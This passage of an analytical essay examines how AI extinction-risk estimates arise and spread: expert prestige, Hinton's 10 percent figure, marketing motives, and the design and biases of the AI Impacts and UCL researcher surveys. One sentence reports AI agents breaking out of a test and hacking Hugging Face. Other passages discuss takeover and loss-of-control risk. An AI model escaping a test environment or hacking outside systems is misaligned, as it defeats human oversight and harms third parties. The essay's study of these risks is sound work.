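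Fame can have the same effect as a confident manner. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines public warnings about AI by prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because their expertise in other fields was undeniable but their knowledge of AI was questionable. He traced the influence of their press statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In a talk titled *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he singled out Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk for popularising doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

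Galanos's study is about who influenced governments, and it can't show whether Hawking or Musk said more than they believed. Its finding that AI experts were absent is also out of date, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other AI researchers have warned of extinction since 2023. In the same talk, Galanos observed that some critics had their own reasons to dislike dramatic claims. Researchers in symbolic AI, an older approach based on explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up.

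Mathematicians are having a similar argument about prestige. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) criticises Jacob Tsimerman for predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman objects that Tsimerman spoke with "the authority of a newly awarded Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics, and calls the prediction as irresponsible as saying that AI will soon kill everyone. But Tsimerman was at least talking about his own subject, while Klainerman, also a mathematician, predicts that humans will continue to make the major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future. If a medal in mathematics doesn't qualify someone to forecast AI, it doesn't qualify them to make sceptical forecasts either.

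### How a guess becomes a quoted number

A carefully qualified answer can become an overstatement when others repeat it. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, gave such an answer on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, in a post with 9.6 million views, according to MyJoyOnline.

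The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he too saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*. In the fuller account in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton replied that the risk was extremely difficult to estimate because people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume it was as low as 1 percent. He said 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

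In this exchange, Hinton accepted a number that Derbyshire offered him, and he might have found 5 or 25 percent equally reasonable. Derbyshire then repeated the part of his answer about 10 percent. He said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

Newsnight's post about the interview on X quoted these last three remarks but not his comment that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reprinted the post with reactions from seven people. One wrote that Derbyshire's reaction "gave me chills". None mentioned the uncertainty, though The Poke presumably chose the most striking comments. A later NDTV article stated that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. Nobody had invented a quotation, but NDTV had replaced Hinton's "not unreasonable"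 with "there is".

Hinton has also used nearly the same figure for different events and periods. The table draws on reports from Fortune, NDTV and NDTV Profit, Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, and 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about Hinton's interview with The Guardian.

| Interview | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Radio 4, 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years |
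| CBS, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None in the quotation |
| Newsnight, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| NDTV, September 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes catastrophic harm | None reported |
| The Guardian, autumn 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | The next few decades |

If the risk stayed constant, the 10 percent per decade that Hinton accepted on Newsnight would add up to 27 percent over 30 years, which is higher than the 10 to 20 percent he gave for that period in 2024. He may have become more worried. According to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he told Newsnight that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer.

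He may also be using the number to mean "serious". According to 凤凰网, he told The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of overturning. His figure resembles the message "high" in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, from which listeners learn only that the speaker's evidence is above some threshold. Anyone who uses his figure in a calculation treats it as more precise than he says it is.

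Two of Hinton's remarks are stronger than his caveats justify. If nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, as he says, it is unclear why 1 percent is very foolish and 10 percent is not. He also told CBS, as Fortune reported, that pretty much all experts could agree the chance of a takeover was very likely between 1 and 99 percent. But Yann LeCun had already compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is far below 1 percent.

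### Marketing and profits

People often explain alarming statements as advertising. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that the investor Michael Burry has suggested two motives for AI companies' warnings. Progress may have slowed and left their leaders needing an excuse, or the leaders may be stressing how powerful their AI is to raise their companies' value before selling shares to the public.

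Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026 while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning of catastrophe. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that if the AI bubble bursts, the new investors can't say Amodei didn't warn them. A warning may therefore protect a company from complaints as well as impress buyers. But it may frighten customers away and encourage governments to restrict the product, so it's unclear whether the company gains overall.

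Jacob Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing when he resigned, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post quoted by PBS News Hour. He claimed that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. If so, they were understating their fear in public. The marketing theory also does not easily explain some early warnings. Sam Altman made the remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, which Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him, in early 2015. He and others founded OpenAI months later, so the remark cannot have been an advertisement for its products.

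Those who reassure the public face the same kind of charge. Hinton told NDTV that people like Huang have "a large financial interest" in not slowing down AI, because Huang wants to sell more chips. According to Стандарт's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030*, a Bulgarian report on his CBS News interview, Huang said that people who predict the end of the world by 2030 must have hidden motives, perhaps politics or a wish for attention.

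Huang's argument about evidence is better. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's figure (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton would partly agree, since he calls the figure a gut feeling, but Huang's own figure of 0 percent doesn't come from a tested method either.

Almost any statement about AI risk can be explained by the speaker's self-interest. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote with Blake Richards and others that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. A critic could say that he is protecting his employer from regulation. If he had called extinction likely, the same critic could have accused him of advertising the power of Google's technology. A safety researcher who warns of disaster may be protecting her funding, and one who says there is little danger may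 be hoping for a job at an AI company. These explanations may sometimes be true, but they don't distinguish a sincere statement from an exaggerated one if they fit both equally well.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as International Business Times Australia reported. Senior employees probably know the most about the company's systems, so their concern may be well informed. But they probably also own the most shares, so someone who thinks the warnings are marketing would expect the same pattern.

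Accusations about what people do are easier to check than accusations about their motives. Hinton told NDTV that AI companies say they want regulation but usually oppose any particular proposal. Researchers could check this by comparing the companies' public statements with their lobbying on specific bills. His claim that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks but prefer to make money would be much harder to check. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reported that claim in Romanian, and Hinton described it as his belief.

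### Telling exaggeration from sincere belief

People can sincerely believe that AI will lead to catastrophe, or that it is safe, because the theory is too vague to rule out either view. Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have tended to make strong claims since the field's early days. He blames opportunism, but also the field's vague core assumptions and many unknowns.

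Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a statistical test for exaggeration. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster's errors are unrelated to her forecasts. But when the forecaster in the contest says 22.4, the true number is 20 on average, so her forecasts tend to be too far from the common view. When she says 15 to build a reputation with a naive audience, they tend to be too close to it. Researchers could look for these patterns in an AI expert's forecasts of test scores or product releases, whose outcomes are soon known. But an expert who sincerely overrates her own evidence makes the same errors as one who exaggerates on purpose, so the test can show that her forecasts are too extreme but not that she disbelieves them.

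To detect deliberate exaggeration, researchers need to know what the same person says when she has less to gain from exaggerating. Private letters and internal company messages that become public in court could provide this evidence, especially if the writer didn't expect outsiders to read them. Anonymous surveys may also help, but anonymity doesn't guarantee candour. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of an anonymous survey of economic forecasters, which concluded that the anonymous forecasters have similar incentives to those whose names are public.

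Giving up a job is also evidence of what an expert believes. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon left Anthropic shortly before its shares went on sale. Both choices suggest conviction, though a resignation also attracts attention. By the day after Coxon resigned, his post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour.

A loan can test a belief in near-certain doom. Suppose a sceptic gives an expert 1,000 dollars today, and she must repay 3,000 in ten years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest and inflation, she should expect to gain if she thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above two thirds. Her expected repayment is 150 dollars if she believes the chance is 95 percent, but 2,400 if she says 95 and believes 20. Refusing the loan would be weak evidence that she exaggerates, because she may dislike debt, but accepting it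 eagerly would be stronger evidence that she means what she says.

Reassuring statements need a different test, because an expert who says the risk is zero has nothing to gain from such a loan. It would be more revealing if a company treated loss of control as a serious possibility in its internal plans while its chief executive told the public it could not happen.

Researchers could also check whether a person's other positions fit the stated belief. Yudkowsky wants a complete stop to the training of superhuman AI. In 2023 he wrote in Time that countries that break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. Milder proposals would probably have won support more easily, so his choice of these suggests that he believes what he says about extinction.

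Finally, incentives change over time. If executives exaggerate to raise the value of their companies, their warnings should become stronger before a share sale and weaker when legislators are drafting restrictions. Altman's answer to the Senate in 2023 was milder than his remark in 2015, when he had no AI products to sell. But he may have changed his mind in those eight years, so researchers would need many statements by many executives to separate the effect of money from the effect of new evidence.

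## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running anonymous survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace has led it through four rounds since 2016. How well its figures represent the views of AI researchers in general depends on whom AI Impacts invited, who replied and how it worded the questions.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

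AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year and whose email address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, which brought the list to about 20,000 people. The paper can be on any topic, including one as far from AI risk as film recommendation. A philosopher who has written books on AI risk isn't invited without a paper at one of these venues.

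The invitation is deliberately vague, so that people's views about risk do not affect whether they reply. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". An older survey's invitation revealed more. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint a letter they sent to the 100 most cited researchers in the field before 2014. They told recipients that the results would go into Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could guess the survey's purpose from the title and might have deleted the message. Bostrom and Müller evidently saw the problem, because they urged people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

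Recipients can learn something about the ESPAI from its invitation, because it links to earlier rounds and a few of them recognise Grace's name. In 2022 she sent the invitation with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. The logos did not systematically affect how many people replied, although AI Impacts cautions that this was not a careful experiment.

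Respondents receive $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and people who do not reply at first get several reminders. The payment is meant to attract people with no particular interest in the subject, who would otherwise be the most likely to ignore the email. These payments cost about $100,000 in 2023.

AI Impacts has more survey questions than anyone could answer in 15 minutes, so it shows most of them to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. The people who answer each question are therefore a fair sample of all respondents. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test the effect of wording. If two random groups see slightly different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

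Everyone who took the 2023 survey was supposed to answer two questions that mentioned extinction, and 97 percent answered one and 95 percent answered the other. Only about a quarter answered a question about extinction within 100 years, because the others answered a different version. Some critics saw the low number and wrongly concluded that most people had skipped the question.

### The exact questions

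One of the two questions is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts (2022) told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Respondents divide their probability among five outcomes for HLMI's overall long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

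The other question comes near the end and has three versions. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and contain the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe. They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline.

| Version | Cause named | Deadline | Share of respondents who saw it | Median in 2023 |
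|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | About half | 5% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | About a quarter | 10% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | About a quarter | 5% |

One person could not coherently hold all of these median estimates. Any catastrophe that happens because people cannot control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the control version should never get a higher answer than the general one, but its median was twice as high. Each respondent was randomly assigned one version, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. This is a framing effect, and it suggests that readers should treat medians of 5 percent and 10 percent from this survey as roughly the same result.

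Grace draws a more modest conclusion from the three versions. If the median researcher thinks the risk within 100 years is 5 percent, that researcher must also think the risk over all time is at least 5 percent. The median changes with the wording, but it was at least 5 percent in every version.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents and included only the question with five outcomes. In 2022 AI Impacts added the general and control versions of the direct question, and in 2023 it added the 100-year version. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as otherwise nearly identical, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

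| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Medians on the catastrophe questions | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 5%, 5% and 10% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 10% on the general version | 2042 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the survey round that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. On the question with five outcomes, the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to an extremely bad outcome and 10 percent to an extremely good one. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the means as 9 and 23 percent. Many respondents therefore saw a real chance of both, and quoting only the 9 percent leaves out that they were more hopeful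 than fearful on average.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' estimate of when HLMI would become more likely than not moved about 12 years earlier, but their median estimates of the risk of catastrophe did not change. If most respondents had thought the danger came mainly from having too little time to prepare, their risk estimates should have risen. They may have thought timing mattered little, or answered each question without considering the other.

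### The latest round

AI Impacts sent out the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the summary, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the 2023 round had many more respondents. The detailed figures here come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. They then excluded 23 percent of the responses because those people had been invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Grace had earlier criticised a rival survey led from University College London (UCL) for a similar exclusion of about 20 percent, though her own survey at least gives a reason unrelated to people's answers.

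In the latest round, the median answer to the general question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, up from 5 and 16.2 percent in 2023. Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two points, so respondents were somewhat more worried on average, but not nearly twice as worried. As at the Harvard lecture, a few people near the middle can move a median a long way. If 52 of 100 researchers say 5 percent and the rest say 10 or more, three changes from 5 to 10 are enough to double the median, but they raise the mean by only 0.15 points.

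Portfolio also combined the answers to all three versions of the question, from 1,489 people. Of these, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. The mean was 18.2 percent, and a minority probably accounts for most of it. For example, if the people below 10 percent gave 3 percent on average, and those between 10 and 25 percent gave 13 percent, the remaining quarter would have to average about 52 percent, and their answers would account for almost three quarters of the mean.

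Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster progress, 34 percent chose slower, and 29 percent chose the current pace. The share who chose a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 percent. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

The researchers were also more concerned about other dangers than about rogue AI. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next 30 years, 83 percent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Someone can see a 10 percent chance of losing control of the future and still be more concerned about deepfakes, because deepfakes are already here and losing control remains unlikely.

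### What has changed since December 2024

The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents had not seen OpenAI's agents break out of a test and hack Hugging Face, or heard Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon warn of extinction. They also answered before 2026, when some users began to hand routine work to AI agents that could contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the L.A. Times. These events may have raised researchers' estimates of the risk, or lowered them among those impressed that the damage was limited.

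The website Cybernews ran a newer poll of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is lower than the 51 percent in the ESPAI, although a "catastrophe" could include events far milder than extinction. But with 103 people, sampling error alone can move such a share by nearly ten points in either direction. The groups surveyed also differ, because Cybernews included people who had contributed only to preprints, papers that have not been through peer review, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The two polls therefore do not show whether opinion has changed.

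The ESPAI probably also underrepresents employees of the companies that build the most capable systems, because these companies now publish less at the six venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. If Hubinger and Coxon describe their colleagues accurately, including more of these employees would raise the estimates.

### Who did not answer

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest round did not respond. If they have the same opinions as those who did, a sample of 1,580 is more than enough. Non-response bias arises when people's opinions affect whether they take part. Thomas Dietterich's opinions seem to have affected his decision when he refused to take a survey on such questions. If many researchers who find the subject silly also refuse, the published estimates are too high.

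Grace answered this objection in an FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025 about the 2023 round. She points out that large surveys usually have low response rates. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but suggested that the rate would be only about 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The UCL survey, which recruited researchers in a similar way, had a response rate of 4 percent.

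People who opened the 2023 survey had little opportunity to leave in protest. About 15 percent looked at it without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Even if the 5 percent who left early and another 5 percent who skipped the direct question had been the least worried people in the sample, the median would still be 5 percent, because that is also the answer 45 percent of the way up the current ranking.

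Grace also checked whether worried people had inflated the result. Respondents said how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3 percent called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median was still 5 percent. People who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about it.

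This check can account for enthusiasts who answered but not for sceptics who didn't, because it only selects among respondents. There is little direct evidence about the people who didn't respond. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as support for slowing down AI or less attention to systemic problems. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions.

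If that guess is about right, the latest figures change only slightly. Of every 100 people invited, 90 did not respond. Suppose 9 of those 90 refused on principle and all think the risk is close to zero, while the other 81 resemble the respondents. The share of all 100 who put the risk at 10 percent or more would fall from 51 percent to 46, and the median would fall below 10 percent.

The bias could be larger than this. If researchers whose estimate is 10 percent or higher were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 34 percent. They would have to be about nine times as likely to respond for their true share to be as low as 10 percent. A bias that strong is implausible because the invitation was vague and respondents were paid, but the low response rate means nobody can rule it out. Grace suggests offering some people much more than 50 dollars. If the extra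 money brought in researchers with lower estimates, the difference would show how large the bias is.

Other kinds of selection may have the opposite effect. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Women were also less likely to respond, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. *Thousands of AI Authors* covers researchers who chose AI as a career, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is unclear how this affects estimates of the risk, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful could expect more benefit, more danger or both.

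### Whether the questions suggest their own answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that wording the questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The wording could do this by influencing respondents, or by influencing the public when journalists report the results.

A respondent who had never thought about extinction might infer from the question that serious people consider it possible, and answer 5 percent to be polite. Grace replies that the survey is not mostly about extinction, and that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw the word "extinction". Comparing the two halves' answers about catastrophe would at least show whether the order of the questions matters.

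The 2023 results give the critics some support. The same people gave an average of 9 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome when dividing their probability among five outcomes, but an average of 16.2 percent to the general version of the direct question. Going by the wording alone, the first figure should be higher, because the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI exists and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents probably gave the catastrophe less weight when they could see the good outcomes beside it. Some people also use large round numbers such as 50 percent to mean that they have no idea, which is harder to do when five numbers have to add up to 100.

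The median was 5 percent in both cases, so this effect mainly concerns people with high estimates. The median, which shows what the typical researcher answered, is therefore more reliable than the mean.

Any organisation that asks about extinction will produce headlines about it. Critics in Scientific American's article objected more broadly that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, has made AI one of its main worries and draws attention away from discrimination and privacy. Others have accused AI Impacts of seeking results that please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend 100,000 dollars on reducing bias in order to be free to introduce it. This is a reasonable reply about intentions, but readers do not have to rely on it, because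 AI Impacts has published the questions and anyone can judge the wording.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

A respondent who answers 10 percent might put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 9 percent. Another might put extinction at 9 percent and disempowerment at 1 percent. Their survey answers would be identical, and a headline reporting that researchers see "a 10 percent chance of extinction" would overstate the first respondent's estimate tenfold.

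Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. She wanted to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. But she concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, since several commented on other disasters, and AI researchers seem more concerned about those in conversation. She adds that respondents may associate the two words with different causes, like the fast and slow routes Stuart Russell described.

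People also disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. A researcher who expects machines to run the world permanently and look after humans well could count this as disempowerment in the direct question, but as "on balance good" in the question with five outcomes. Such answers would be another reason for the gap between 16.2 and 9 percent. AI Impacts could find out how common such answers are by asking about extinction and disempowerment in separate questions, each shown to a random half of its respondents.

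### What AI researchers know about the future

Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in charts in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One reader of the charts objected that such a broad group could hardly all be experts. Another replied that "expert" referred to machine learning and did not imply special knowledge of risk. The survey's organisers agree that very few respondents have thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

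Respondents give inconsistent answers even to questions closer to their work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The two dates ought to be similar, since an occupation is a set of tasks. The peer-reviewed version of the results, by Grace, Korzekwa and others, gives a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the latest round the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large.

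AI researchers' forecasts of automation move by half a century when the wording of the question changes, so their estimates of extinction risk are unlikely to be precise. The estimates also vary so widely between individuals that most of them must be far from the truth. Grace accepts both points, but her first reason for asking is to find out whether researchers are worried at all, and for that the survey only has to measure what they believe. If a company's engineers privately gave a new bridge a one in ten chance of collapse, their opinion would be important news even if they could not explain how they arrived at the number. But engineers have seen bridges collapse, so they have more evidence for such an estimate than AI researchers, who have never seen an existential catastrophe.

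The survey also misses people who think no estimate is possible. Respondents can skip a question, but hardly any do, so a researcher who objects on principle to giving a number either gives one anyway or never takes part. A less formal survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet did record this view. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts for the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group, which a median would have left out, said that too little is known for an estimate.

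### Does "5 percent" mean 5 percent?

People rarely think about very unlikely events in percentages. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible might write 1 or 5 percent because those are the small numbers that come to mind. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others suggests that this effect could be large. One group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

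If AI researchers' answers shrank as much, the ESPAI's headline figures would be meaningless. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. A person who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. In the latest round, a quarter of respondents also gave 25 percent or more, and few of them can have meant "almost zero". Some answers of 1 percent probably do stand for something much smaller, but correcting them would not change the median. Even if a fifth of respondents wrote 1 percent and meant zero, the mean would fall by only 0.2 points.

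She also notes that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once. And she argues that if people had misjudged the scale, they should lower their estimates as they think more, but respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

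Karger's respondents received both the examples and the unfamiliar format. The examples may have lowered their answers, because people who have just read about lightning might naturally compare the chance of extinction with that of a lightning strike and settle on a number of similar size. Percentages may likewise raise answers, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is one in a hundred. So the result does not show that the lower estimates are the sincere ones. A more troubling possibility is that many people have no settled probability of extinction and give whichever number the question makes easy.

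AI Impacts could test this objection, because it already assigns versions of its questions at random. It could ask some researchers for "1 in X" without examples, and show others the examples but let them answer in percentages. If both groups still had medians near 5 or 10 percent, the objection would be much weaker. Until someone runs this experiment on AI researchers, it is safer to read "5 percent" as "small, but too large to ignore" than to use it in a calculation.

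### A panel chosen at random

In the latest results, 74 percent of respondents put the risk below 25 percent. If organisers drew four panellists at random from the respondents, about 30 percent of such panels (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74) would include nobody who put the risk at 25 percent or more, even though the organisers had not excluded anyone.

It is a little more likely, at 37 percent, that two of the four panellists are at 10 percent or above and two are below. There are six ways to choose which two are at 10 percent or above, and each has a probability of 0.51² × 0.49². The table gives the chances for every possible panel.

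| Panellists out of four | Chance that this many are at 10% or more | Chance that this many are at 25% or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 30% |
| One | 24% | 42% |
| Two | 37% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 5% |
| Four | 7% | Under 1% |

A debate staged two against two, like the one in Toronto, always splits its speakers evenly. This roughly matches the respondents, who divide almost equally around the 10 percent mark. But organisers also look for speakers whose views are far apart. Only about 10 percent of panels of four respondents picked at random would have two people at 25 percent or more and two below 10 percent, while 68 percent would include at least one person between 10 and 25 percent. The two-sided format leaves out people in that middle range, who think the danger is serious but that things will probably turn out well.

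The survey's weaknesses also affect these numbers. If people who put the probability at 25 percent or higher were twice as likely as everyone else to respond, they would make up only 15 percent of the field, and the chance that a panel drawn from the whole field included none of them would rise from 30 to 52 percent. A panel drawn from one frontier company's staff could be very different again, because the survey reached few of them.

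## Surveys that ask about AI risk in other ways

Half of the researchers in the latest ESPAI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent or more. In another large survey, only about 3 percent named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. Both results can be accurate, because a person's main worry isn't necessarily the danger they think is most likely or worst. Other organisers have asked how much damage AI might do within five years, or what researchers should aim for, and the answers to those questions also differ.

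### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered this open question in their own words, whereas a closed question would have given them a list or a scale. An open question doesn't prompt people to mention extinction, but someone then has to sort thousands of different answers.

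O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 survey answers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They tried software first, found it unhelpful and read the answers themselves. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then revised these into 51 labels and gave each answer up to three.

| Label | Share of answers | What a typical answer mentioned |
|---|---|---|
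| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals, armies or greedy companies using AI |
| Misuse | 9.9% | A powerful tool in the wrong hands |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Fake news that influences voters |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Mass unemployment among office workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Important decisions made by AI that may not share human interests |
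| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over, human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The arrival of AGI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing power as AI becomes more capable |

Existential risk came sixteenth, well below hype. But its rank depends partly on how the team divided the answers. The team labelled fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" separately from fear of extinction, although a permanent loss of control is also an existential catastrophe. Together, the last four labels in the table cover at most 10.4 percent of answers, about as many as malicious use. The team also divided worries about how people use AI, though, and nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Loss of control is therefore a minority worry whether or not related labels are combined.

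The answers about misuse are hard to interpret. Karanam, the team's main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant. Some may have meant students cheating, and others an engineered pandemic.

Karanam answers her own question in the subtitle with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because a researcher who names misinformation first may also be concerned about extinction. Karanam adds that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

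The same survey also shows how much a list can change the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers choose harms from a list written for the British public, the use of data without consent, disinformation and cybercrime were the three most common choices. In the open question, only 4 percent of answers were about privacy and 1.1 percent about training data. Respondents could choose several harms from the list, which explains part of the difference. The list probably also reminded them of problems they take seriously but would not have mentioned unprompted.

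### How a 10 percent risk can be almost nobody's main worry

Suppose 50 of 100 researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent, and the other 50 put it at 1 percent. All 100 are 90 percent sure that criminals will use AI for fraud on a huge scale. When asked for their main worry, 97 name fraud because it is so likely, and 3 name existential catastrophe because it would be so bad. One survey could then report that half of the researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, and another that only 3 percent name it as their main worry, even though the researchers' views are the same in both.

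The three who name extinction might be among those who put its probability at 1 percent, so the share of people who name a danger doesn't measure how many of them think it is likely.

Respondents in the ESPAI could sincerely give extinction a 10 percent chance without ranking it far above fraud, because people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. They also tend to worry about things they have already seen or can do something about. A sceptic could still reasonably doubt the estimates, since a 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than the harm from fraud. Some respondents may indeed have written a number that means little to them.

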